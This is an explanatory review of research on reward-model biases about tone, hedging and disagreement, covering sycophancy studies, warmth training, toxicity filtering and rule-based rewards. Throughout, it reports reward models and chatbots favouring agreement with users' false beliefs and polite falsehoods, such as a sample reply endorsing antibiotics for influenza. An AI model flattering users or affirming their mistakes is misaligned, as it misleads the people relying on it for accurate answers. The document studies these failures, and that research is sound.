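Three of the five models preferred the wrong answer more than half the time when only the correct one was hedged. The OpenAssistant model's accuracy fell the least, mainly because it was no better than chance on these questions even without hedges.

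Some penalty for hedging is reasonable, because a correct answer is more useful when stated directly, as with antibiotics and influenza. But a hedge on a wrong answer at least warns the reader, and when the four newer models compared two versions of the same wrong answer to a math question, they favored the hedged one at most 5.6% of the time. The one clear exception was on a set of questions with plausible wrong answers, where the AllenAI model favored hedged wrong answers 62.6% of the time.

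The correction doesn't require retraining. A reward model represents each answer internally as a long list of numbers, h, before it calculates a score. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists over hedged answers and over direct ones, and scaled the difference to a length of 1. This gives a direction, p, that represents hedging. They then removed the part of every answer's list that lies along it:

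corrected h = h − (p · h) p

Accuracy had fallen by an average of 22.6 points, but now it rose by 0.4, and the models' average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. On all four datasets, every model still preferred the direct version of the correct answer when it had ranked the question's answers correctly. When it had ranked them wrongly, it preferred the hedged version in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset.

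Fein and colleagues didn't test emphatic wording, so the finding that it scores lower than plain statements still depends on one old model and a set of short openings.

### Confidence that hides mistakes

Raters may reward confidence partly because it keeps them from noticing errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in different styles, including an authoritative, assertive and persuasive one and a cautious, defensive and uncertain one. Separate groups of crowd workers then rated the texts for quality, assertiveness and specific kinds of error. The researchers checked a sample themselves to estimate the real error rates.

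Crowd workers missed many factual errors, and missed more in assertive texts. They also marked more factual errors in cautious texts than in texts written without instructions to be assertive or cautious, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. Across all the texts, assertiveness correlated with perceived quality (0.68).

The instructions changed content as well as tone. Cautious texts tended to be shorter and contain fewer claims that could be wrong, and the models refused the task in 24% of cases, compared with 3.5% normally. Hosking and colleagues excluded the refusals when they compared error rates. They also point out that causation could run the other way, with people perceiving good answers as more assertive.

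Factual errors lowered overall quality ratings much less than refusals did. A reward model trained on such ratings would learn to value confident wording more reliably than accuracy. It would favor a confident falsehood as much as a confident correction, and raters are less likely to catch a falsehood when it is stated confidently. Hosking and colleagues suggest using a pool of trained annotators, which should reduce the problem if the annotators check facts.

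### Politeness, bluntness and condescension

No published audit seems to have measured how reward models score blunt or condescending answers. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, but it analyzes the human choices that reward models learn from. A language model marks which of two answers shows more of a trait, and software compares those marks with people's choices. The result is a number from −1 to 1, which is positive when people tend to choose the answer with more of the trait and near zero when the trait rarely distinguishes the two answers.

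They applied this to 10,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Confident statements scored +0.10 and factual correctness +0.11, while an avoidant tone scored −0.07 and admitting limitations or uncertainty −0.05. These associations are weak but consistent with the tests of reward models. In PRISM, a collection of about 8,000 conversations on controversial subjects, people also preferred confidence, along with more polite and less casual language.

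The labels behind these numbers are imperfect. When two of the researchers labeled a sample by hand, they barely agreed beyond chance on whether a pair of answers differed in politeness (a kappa of 0.09) or confidence (0.10). The language model also tended to mark the same answer as both more confident and more correct, so its votes can't fully separate the two. Findeis and colleagues' list of 40 traits doesn't include bluntness or condescension.

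*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* lists biases toward long answers and exclamation marks, as in "Sure!". Cheerful emphasis may therefore raise a score, even though the phrase "I'm sure it's" lowered it.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite answers with more or less jargon, or in vaguer or more precise terms. An audit of condescension could use the same method to turn the plain reply about antibiotics into the condescending one, then compare their scores. Until someone does this, the preference for politeness in PRISM is only a hint that "Oh dear" would lower an answer's score.

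### Contradicting the user

A correction, unlike an answer that is merely confident, disagrees with someone, and reward models may penalize it for that reason. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They then compared the reward model's scores for an answer that agreed with the user and one that corrected them.

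The reward model scored an answer that agreed with the user's misconception above an unexplained correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the agreeing answer. But on the hardest misconceptions, those Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

The 95% doesn't isolate the effect of contradicting someone, because the agreeing answers also had the advantage in detail and polish. People wrote the bare corrections, while a language model wrote the agreeing answers, which another reward model picked as the best of 4,096 attempts. The comparison with explained corrections is fairer, although only the agreeing answers went through that selection. It suggests that a correction needs to give its reason, as the plain reply about antibiotics does.

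Crowd workers who compared the agreeing answers with explained corrections also tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. They had no internet access and probably found some of the false arguments convincing. Wounded pride can't explain their choices, because they were judging someone else's mistake. More ratings from people who don't know the subject would do little to reduce these errors.

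Sharma and colleagues also analyzed 15,000 human choices from Anthropic's data. Answers that matched the user's views were somewhat more likely to be chosen, all else equal, but so were truthful answers. No single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

Fein and colleagues offer a cleaner test because their competing answers are short and similar in form. They kept only questions that a reward model got right, then added a suggestion from the user, so any wrong choice after that must come from the changed prompt.

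| Reward model | Sides with a wrong suggestion | Sides with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

A reward model unaffected by the user's opinion would score 0% in the middle column and 100% in the last. The AllenAI model shows the clearest deference, since it almost never switched away from a correct answer that the user supported but did so for more than half of those the user contradicted. The OpenAssistant model's result is weaker evidence of deference because it dropped the correct answer 40% of the time even when the user had suggested it, so its choices seem to shift with any change to the prompt.

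The correction that worked for hedging failed for agreement. Removing the direction for agreement made the models side less often with wrong users, but it also made them side less often with users who were right, or caused other losses. Agreement often indicates a good answer, so a reward model can't treat it as irrelevant.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) make the same point about human choices in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They had a language model grade answers in three datasets on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation of the user's claim. They then compared how often people chose the more agreeable answer with how often they chose the less agreeable one. The last two columns give the difference between these shares for two kinds of claim.

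| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Chosen answer less agreeable | Difference for valid factual claims | Difference for false moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +14.5 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +14.2 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +4.1 points | −2.3 points |

In every dataset, the most common result was that both answers were equally agreeable. In HH-RLHF, the dataset Sharma and colleagues analyzed, the preference for agreement was much stronger when the user was right. Community Alignment's annotators, who come from five countries, had almost no preference overall and a slight one against agreeing with false moral claims. More worryingly, Chatbot Arena voters favored agreement most strongly on false claims about morals and relationships, and their preference was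 about twice as large when the stakes were high (16.3 points) as when they were low (7.8 points).

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these data don't support the broad explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter. But their main breakdown doesn't give results for false factual claims, which would be the closest match to a user who believes antibiotics cure influenza. A reward model may also fail to learn the distinction people make. If most claims in its training data are valid, agreeing is usually right, and the model may learn what *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) calls an "agreement is good" heuristic.

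Replacing human raters with a language model and written principles doesn't necessarily stop a reward model from favoring sycophancy. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to the judgments of Google's Gemma, guided by Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, yet the reward model gave sycophancy a positive weight. The researchers could see the problem because this kind of reward model lists a separate weight for each behavior, while an ordinary one returns only a total score. They could then fit a version in which undesirable behaviors can't raise the score.

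Reward models also can't account for all the sycophancy in chatbots. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found that most of it was present before training on preferences began.

### Which of the two reward models penalize

Both old and new reward models score direct answers well above hedged ones, and people also tend to choose direct answers. The evidence here shows no general penalty on assertiveness. The only sign that an answer can sound too certain is one model's lower score for "I'm sure it's."

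There is better evidence that reward models penalize contradicting the user, but the size of the penalty varies widely. In the test by Fein and colleagues, it ranged from under a quarter of cases to more than half. In the test by Sharma and colleagues, an explained correction usually beat agreement. Giving reasons, as experts often do, should therefore help, though length can count against an explanation. On math problems, the AllenAI model picked the correct answer over a wrong one 81% of the time when the correct answer was concise and 56% when it was long-winded.

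*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) argues that training on human preferences makes chatbots state things with unwarranted confidence, because raters reward fluent, courteous answers and mark down admissions of ignorance. The argument is philosophical and presents no new measurements, though the results on hedging support part of it. DeVilling goes too far in describing the rewards as a landscape "where truth carries no gradient". Sharma and colleagues found that truthful answers were more likely to win, and Findeis and colleagues found the same for factually correct ones.

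Suppose a user tells a chatbot they plan to take antibiotics for influenza. A reward model biased against both hedging and disagreement would give its lowest scores to a tentative correction, such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think that won't work". A plain correction would lose points only for disagreeing. The most dangerous reply, a confident "Yes, antibiotics will clear that up", would lose points for neither. An expert's endorsement might also affect the score, as it does with language-model judges, but nobody seems to have tested this on reward models.

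This example assumes that the two biases add up, which may be wrong. A reward model might penalize a hedge less when it softens a disagreement. To test this, researchers could take several hundred false claims and write four answers of equal length to each: a hedged and an unhedged agreement, and a hedged and an unhedged correction. They could also add a condescending version of the correction to measure how much reward models penalize the tone itself.

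## What models learn when tone stands in for harm

If a reward model penalizes blunt wording, a chatbot trained on its scores might learn to correct people more gently or to stop correcting them. A simple formula shows when to expect each result. Experiments on real chatbots partly support its predictions, but they also show that training on tone can affect accuracy in ways the formula doesn't account for.

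### When a polite falsehood wins

Suppose that a reward model scores each answer like this:

reward = correctness − w × bluntness

Correctness is 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one. Bluntness runs from 0 to 1, and w is its weight. A user with influenza asks a chatbot whether antibiotics will cure it, and the chatbot could give one of three answers.

| Answer | Reward | If w = 0.5 | If w = 1.5 |
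|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt and correct: "No. Antibiotics do NOT cure influenza, full stop." | 1 − w | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Polite and false: "Good thinking! They should clear it right up." | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Polite and correct: "I'm sorry you're ill. Antibiotics won't help, because influenza is a virus." | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The polite falsehood scores higher than the blunt correction when w is above 1. For a milder correction, with a bluntness of 0.5, w would have to be above 2.

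The polite correct answer scores 1 whatever the weight of the bluntness penalty, so if the chatbot can produce that answer, training will favor it and the penalty won't reduce accuracy.

But a classifier may count disagreement itself as blunt, as Claude Haiku seemed to do in Yue's tests. If even the gentlest correction has a bluntness of 0.4, the best correct answer scores 1 − 0.4w, and the falsehood scores higher when w is above 2.5.

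The chatbot may also rarely produce polite corrections to begin with. How much this matters depends on β, the strength of the training penalty for straying from its starting point. In the ideal case, each answer's share of the chatbot's replies after training is proportional to:

share before training × e^(reward/β)

The table applies this with w = 1.5 and β = 0.2 to a chatbot that often gives polite corrections and to one that almost never does.

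| Answer | Often polite: before | Often polite: after | Rarely polite: before | Rarely polite: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt and correct | 60% | 0.3% | 60% | 8% |
| Polite and false | 30% | 2% | 39.9% | 67% |
| Polite and correct | 10% | 98% | 0.1% | 25% |

Training raises the share of correct answers from 70% to 98% for one chatbot and lowers it from 60% to 33% for the other. In theory, halving β would raise the share of polite corrections in the second chatbot's answers to 98%. But training samples only a few answers to each question, so an answer that comes up once in a thousand attempts may never be rewarded.

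The formula also doesn't measure harm. The polite falsehood about antibiotics scores the same as a harmless polite mistake about a capital city, and a courteous, accurate guide to poisoning someone would get the full score of 1. Raising w can't fix this, because none of these answers is blunt, so the reward needs a separate term for harm.

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) uses a similar formula to study chatbots' existing behavior, fitting a model of polite speech to their answers. One of the model's parameters runs from 0, where a speaker prioritizes social goals, to 1, where the speaker prioritizes being informative.

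### Training models to sound warmer

Training a chatbot on warmer versions of correct answers should be safe if the chatbot copies only their tone. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this on five models, from a small Llama to GPT-4o, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's answers in 1,617 real conversations more warmly, then trained the models on the rewrites. They instructed GPT-4o to keep all factual details and add empathy, reassurance and validation; the full instructions are in the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025).

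The warm models nevertheless made more mistakes. On average, their error rate rose by 4.9 percentage points on general knowledge questions, 5.4 on disinformation, 8.4 on common misconceptions and 8.6 on medical exam questions. The abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points, presumably because it describes particular models under harder conditions. The table shows how the gap between warm and original models depended on what the user said.

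| User's message | Extra errors by warm models (points) |
|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 |
| Question with admiration or deference toward the chatbot | 5.2 |
| Question with an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Question with a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| Question with a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Questions that contain a wrong belief come closest to a situation that calls for correction. In one example, the user asks for the capital of France and adds that it is probably London.

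Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which scored 8.6 points lower on the knowledge test. Warm answers were shorter, but a gap of 7.0 points remained after adjusting for length.

The researchers also trained three of the models on "cold" versions of the same answers, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The changes in error rate ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so the cold style did little damage to accuracy and sometimes improved it. The GPT-4o comparison is weaker because they trained its cold version at a lower learning rate, which would tend to leave it closer to the original model.

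Cold answers also differ in style from the originals, so this control doesn't show what training on the unaltered answers would do. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, ran that test with 15,870 conversations from the same source and three models of about 8 billion parameters. The table shows their published accuracy scores, averaged over the three models.

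| Test | Original models | Trained on unaltered answers | Trained on warm answers | Trained on tone suited to the topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 76% | 69% | 71% | 71% |
| General knowledge | 56% | 49% | 50% | 48% |
| Medical exam questions | 64% | 59% | 59% | 60% |

Training on the unaltered answers did as much damage as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to a mismatch between the conversations and the test questions.

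This result weakens the case against warmth but doesn't overturn it. The cold controls used much larger models, which retraining may harm less. The unaltered answers came from ChatGPT in 2023 or earlier, so imitating them could make a newer model worse. Shi and colleagues also didn't repeat the test in which users add a wrong belief to a factual question. Their own test of sycophancy left little room for a decline, because the original models resisted the user's opinion only about 5% of the time. Running the unaltered control on the larger models, using questions with wrong beliefs added, would do much to settle the dispute.

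Another of their experiments suggests that warmth does matter. They had GPT-4o answer 4,803 prompts twice, once warmly and once in a tone suited to the topic: direct for mathematics, professional for medicine, warm for emotional support, and firm when a user might be seeking agreement. They trained models on each set of answers, then tested whether the models would contradict their own beliefs under pressure. The models trained on mixed tones stayed honest 7 to 29 points more often than those trained only on warm answers.

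Two of the three models were still less honest than before training, and the firm examples reduced sycophancy very little. In the best result, Llama resisted the user's opinion 9.6% of the time, up from 3.7%. GPT-4o wrote each set of answers from scratch, so the warm set may have contained more false agreement as well as warmer phrasing.

Shi and colleagues also trained one model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a reward centered on empathy, which is closer to the formula above. The model's general knowledge score fell from 35% to 29% and its honesty score from 26% to 20%, while its medical exam score rose by two points. The honesty test has only 125 items, so the drop in that score is seven or eight answers from a single training run.

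Such effects vary a good deal between models. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) gave 13 open-weight models personas that varied in agreeableness. Agreeable personas were much more sycophantic in some models, including Llama 3.1 8B, than in others, such as GPT-OSS 20B. The paper recommends explicitly telling an agreeable persona to put accuracy first.

### Removing toxic text before training

A developer can also act on tone before training starts, by discarding text that a toxicity classifier scores highly. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) used Perspective to filter a large collection of web pages this way. Their strictest filter discarded every document that scored above 0.05 and kept 22% of the collection. That threshold is so low that even the neutral sentences in the test by Hede and colleagues scored above it on average.

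The filter did reduce toxicity. When each model continued a harmless prompt 25 times, the unfiltered model produced at least one toxic text 44% of the time, and the filtered model did so 17% of the time. Human raters also found the filtered model less toxic.

But the model trained on filtered text became worse at predicting text, performing about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Its accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage fell from 50% to 35%. Some of this loss may come from having less text to learn from.

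Filtering hurt the model's predictions more for text about actresses than for text about male actors, and more for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets. Welbl and colleagues note that Xu and colleagues (2021) also found that detoxification can amplify social biases. After strong filtering, most of the outputs that Perspective still scored above 0.75 were false positives, and 30% of the filtered model's outputs that it scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

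Welbl and colleagues didn't measure the effect on corrections or expert knowledge. A filter might discard some refutations of hate speech, since Perspective misclassified some in the test by Gligorić and colleagues. That would leave the model with fewer examples of how to answer hateful claims.

In later work, *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) question whether developers should remove toxic text at all. They trained small models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. Models trained on more 4chan text recognized toxicity better, and a moderate amount also improved their general knowledge.

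The models trained with some 4chan text at first wrote more toxic text than the one trained only on clean text. When the researchers adjusted the models' internal activity to suppress toxicity, those trained with some 4chan text became the less toxic ones, though too much 4chan text reversed the benefit. Li and colleagues also cite Longpre and colleagues (2023), who found that filtering out toxic text lowered performance on most subjects in question-answering tests. Neither result is about experts in particular, and 4chan posts are a poor substitute for blunt corrections.

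Filtering by subject removes knowledge much more directly. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from training data, which made learning medicine about 7,000 times less compute-efficient for their largest models. They also found that removing individual words or parts of words did less damage to the models' other abilities than discarding whole documents. If tone works the same way, a filter could cut "you idiot" from a correction and keep the medical content, but they tested only filtering by subject.

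### Written rules about tone

Some developers write down how their chatbots should sound. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* introduces the February 2025 version of the company's rulebook, which makes a warm, empathetic and helpful style the default. OpenAI also wants its models to "give critical feedback when appropriate". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists many of the individual rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) still describes the document as the company's formal framework for model behavior.

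In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, a paper on research at OpenAI, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) used another rule: a chatbot should not be judgmental when it refuses a request. They define judgmental language as criticism of the user's request or moral values, such as "That request is reprehensible." The table gives one interpretation of what each rule protects and how it would affect a reply to the person with influenza.

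| Rule | What it protects | Effect on the reply about antibiotics |
|---|---|---|
| Be warm and empathetic by default | The user's feelings | Favors a kind word before the correction |
| Don't be sycophantic | The user's access to an honest answer | Rules out agreeing that antibiotics will help |
| Express uncertainty | Users who might rely too heavily on a doubtful answer | None, because the answer isn't in doubt |
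| Give information but not regulated advice | Users who need a licensed professional | Allows the general fact, but probably not a personal treatment plan |
| Don't be judgmental when refusing | The dignity of people whose requests the chatbot declines | None, because the reply isn't a refusal |

None of these rules forbids the plain correction, and the rule against sycophancy practically requires it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"*, models should also take clear stances on issues such as disinformation under the 2025 rules. The limit on regulated advice affects how a chatbot presents its expertise. The chatbot can explain what antibiotics do, but it shouldn't act as the user's physician.

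A rule has little effect if training rewards the opposite behavior. *SpecEval* (2025) points out that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model excessively sycophantic, which OpenAI's rules prohibited. A reward that enforced the rule would have better served users who wanted a straight answer.

### Scoring manner and substance separately

Mu and colleagues developed a way to put such rules into the reward. A language model estimates the probability that each of a list of statements is true of an answer, for example that it refuses, that it is judgmental, or that it complies with the request. Training then uses the sum:

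total reward = ordinary reward model's score + w₁ × feature 1 + w₂ × feature 2 + …

The features are these probabilities and combinations of them. The researchers fit the weights to a ranking of sample answers. For a harmful request, a polite refusal ranks highest, then a judgmental refusal, then an answer that complies, however charming. The weights should therefore keep a blunt refusal ahead of polite help with something dangerous, which a penalty on tone alone can't do.

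The method worked well for refusals, scoring 97.1 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for training on human safety ratings and 95.8 for training on helpfulness alone. It needs a capable grader, since the largest model tested judged the statements correctly 94% of the time and the smallest only 44%.

DeepMind's earlier chatbot Sparrow also used separate rules. According to Mu and colleagues, people annotated more than 14,000 conversations to train a second reward model that detects rule violations.

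Mu and colleagues didn't test whether their method preserves factual corrections. The total reward still includes the ordinary reward model's score, so if that model gives answers lower scores for disagreeing with the user, the penalty will still affect the chatbot's training.

By contrast, the judge in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) rates manner and substance on one scale of refusal severity. The worst category includes moralizing or scolding as well as refusing even safe requests, and the judge must choose the most severe category that applies. Read literally, these rules could give the same rating to an answer that scolds the user but provides all the information and an answer that provides none.

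Scoring accuracy as a separate item doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will stay accurate. The empathy reward that Shi and colleagues used included a smaller term in which the judge rated accuracy, logical clarity and similar qualities, but the model's factual recall still declined. The judge had no reference answers to check against, so it may have missed many of the mistakes. A classifier that rewards good reasoning would have a similar weakness, because a falsehood can come with plausible reasons.

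*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes a constraint on training instead of another score. The constraint keeps the chatbot from agreeing with users more often than it did before training, while changing the result of training as little as possible. This should protect some corrections, but it could also stop the chatbot from learning to agree with users who are right.

The best evidence that separate scores are useful comes from testing finished chatbots. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) simulated 500 conversations in which a user pressed for a particular answer over five messages. A judge scored substance and manner separately. A chatbot failed on substance if, for example, it abandoned a sound position without new evidence, or buried its main objection to a draft among minor edits. It failed on manner if it ignored or distorted what the user had shared, or overrode the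 user's choices, but not simply for being blunt.

The researchers tried ordinary instructions, instructions that put accuracy first, and instructions that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth. The table shows failure rates for two of the models.

| Model and instructions | Failed on substance | Failed on manner |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
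| Gemini 3.8 Flash, both | 24.9% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6-Astra, ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6-Astra, accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6-Astra, both | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

A test that scored only sycophancy would have rated the accuracy-first instructions a clear success and missed the rise in cold replies, which occurred in all eight models tested. Asking for both accuracy and warmth kept much of the gain in honesty without the coldness, so current chatbots can often give a polite, correct answer when instructed to. But in the four models that received the combined instructions, failures on substance were 5 to 18 points more common than under the accuracy-first instructions. Pulipaka and colleagues also tuned the combined instructions to their own scoring rules, which probably makes the result look better than it otherwise would.

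The paper advises against using its judge as a reward in training. A chatbot trained on the judge's scores would learn to satisfy one model's interpretation of ten rules, and its behavior could drift away from the honesty and consideration the rules are meant to measure.
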